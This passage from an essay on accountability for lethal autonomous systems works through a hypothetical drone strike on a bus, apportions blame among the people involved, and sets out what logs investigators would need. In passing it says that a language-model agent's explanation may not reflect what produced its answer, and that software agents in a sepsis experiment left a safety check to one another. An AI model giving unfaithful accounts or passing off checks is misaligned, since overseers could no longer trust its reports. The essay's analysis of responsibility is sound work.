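Collecting the money is also difficult, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its authority. In 2016, just 72 of the UN's 193 members accepted it in general, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. Crootof suggests a special tribunal where independent officials could bring claims for victims whose own governments won't. A state that needs the weapons will be reluctant to join, and Russia seems unlikely to pay the families in Zaporizhzhia even if a tribunal ordered it to.

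The payments may also be too small to change how armies fight. The United States paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007, less than the cost of one modern fighter aircraft. Money alone would not give relatives all that Sparrow thinks they deserve, since they could receive a cheque without learning who did what and why. A good compensation scheme would have to include a published investigation.

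### What each person could have done

An investigation of the bus would have to go through the people behind each step. Suppose it found the following.

| Person | What they knew | What they controlled | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the recognition software | It had seen few loaded buses in training | The training pictures and the written warnings | Tested it on loaded buses, or warned the army |
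| Engineer who connected the agents | Only labels passed between them, without the doubt | The format of the messages | Sent the 55 and 40 per cent along with the label |
| Official who accepted the system | Each agent had passed its own test | Whether the army fielded it | Insisted on testing the agents together |
| Commander | Buses used the road at dusk | The hours, the area and the time for each approval | Stopped attacks at dusk, or allowed two minutes |
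| Supervisor | "Launcher, two sightings" | Approval or refusal | Refused, or opened the video if 20 seconds allowed it |

On these facts, the commander probably deserves the most blame. She knew about the buses and could have slowed the approvals more easily than anyone else. The engineer and the official come next, because they had months to notice the problem, while the supervisor had seconds. The developer's share depends on whether the army got a clear warning. The supervisor deserves little blame, unless the second drone's report of a bus was one click away and he had time to open it.

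Small changes in the facts would shift the blame considerably. If the developer had hidden a failed test, he would be the main culprit. If the commander had asked about loaded vehicles and the official had assured her that the software could handle them, much of her blame would pass to him. If the supervisor had seen people at the windows and approved the attack anyway, he might have committed a war crime.

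Each person can also blame someone else, much as the software agents in the sepsis experiment left the safety check to one another. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how this already happens in ordinary air strikes, where the specialist who estimates casualties feels the commander forced an unrealistic figure on him, while the commander believes she acted on good information. Several small faults don't make any one person deserve prison, but they may show that the organisation was badly run, which is another reason to make the state pay.

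### What the logs would have to show

None of these judgements is possible without records. An investigator would need at least:

- the original pictures from both drones, with times and positions
- each agent's full output, including the 40 per cent chance of a bus, and separately what it passed on
- the report that the fusion agent set aside, and any rule that led it to do so
- the exact version of every program, so that investigators can run the case again
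- what the supervisor's screen showed, for how long, and what he opened
- the commander's limits on place and time, and her reasons for them
- earlier errors, test results and warnings, with the names of those who received them.

Above all, investigators need to know where an agent's computations differed from the messages it sent. A log of only the messages would show that one drone reported a launcher and the other a bus. It wouldn't show that the first drone's software had estimated a 40 per cent chance that the vehicle was a bus, so the fusion agent's choice of label would look more reasonable than it was. If the log held the full output, investigators could rerun the case with that doubt included and see whether the vehicle would still have reached the top of the list.

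If the fusion agent is a language model, its explanation of why it kept the label is weaker evidence, because the explanation may not match what produced the answer. Running the model many times with the second report worded differently would give better evidence. The army also shouldn't be the only one holding the records, since it may have to pay.

### The supervisor as scapegoat

The supervisor is the easiest person to blame. His name is on the approval, the log shows the second he gave it, and punishing him does very little harm to the army and its suppliers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". He takes the blame and protects the system and the organisations behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

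Bo describes the same pattern in aviation, where control moved to automated systems but the pilot stayed responsible for the flight. Sparrow saw the danger for commanders. If an army makes the officer who orders a weapon's use answer for everything the weapon does, it meets its duty to the victims by treating the officer unjustly.

Blaming the supervisor would also be bad for safety, because his replacement would get the same label, the same 20 seconds and no sign of the second drone's uncertainty. A rule that some person must always be responsible, like the one in the Geneva experts' report, can make this problem worse if an army complies by naming whoever sits at the screen.

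The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn has suggested a "procurement responsibility" for the officials higher up who acquire such weapons. Crootof objects that this is criminal negligence under another name. But the idea has a lot to recommend it as a basis for career penalties rather than prison sentences. The official who accepts a system could sign a record of which tests it passed and which nobody ran, and the commander could sign for the time she allows for each approval. Before disciplining the supervisor, the army would have to show that the evidence of a bus was available to him, that he had time to look at it, and that he could have refused without harming his career.
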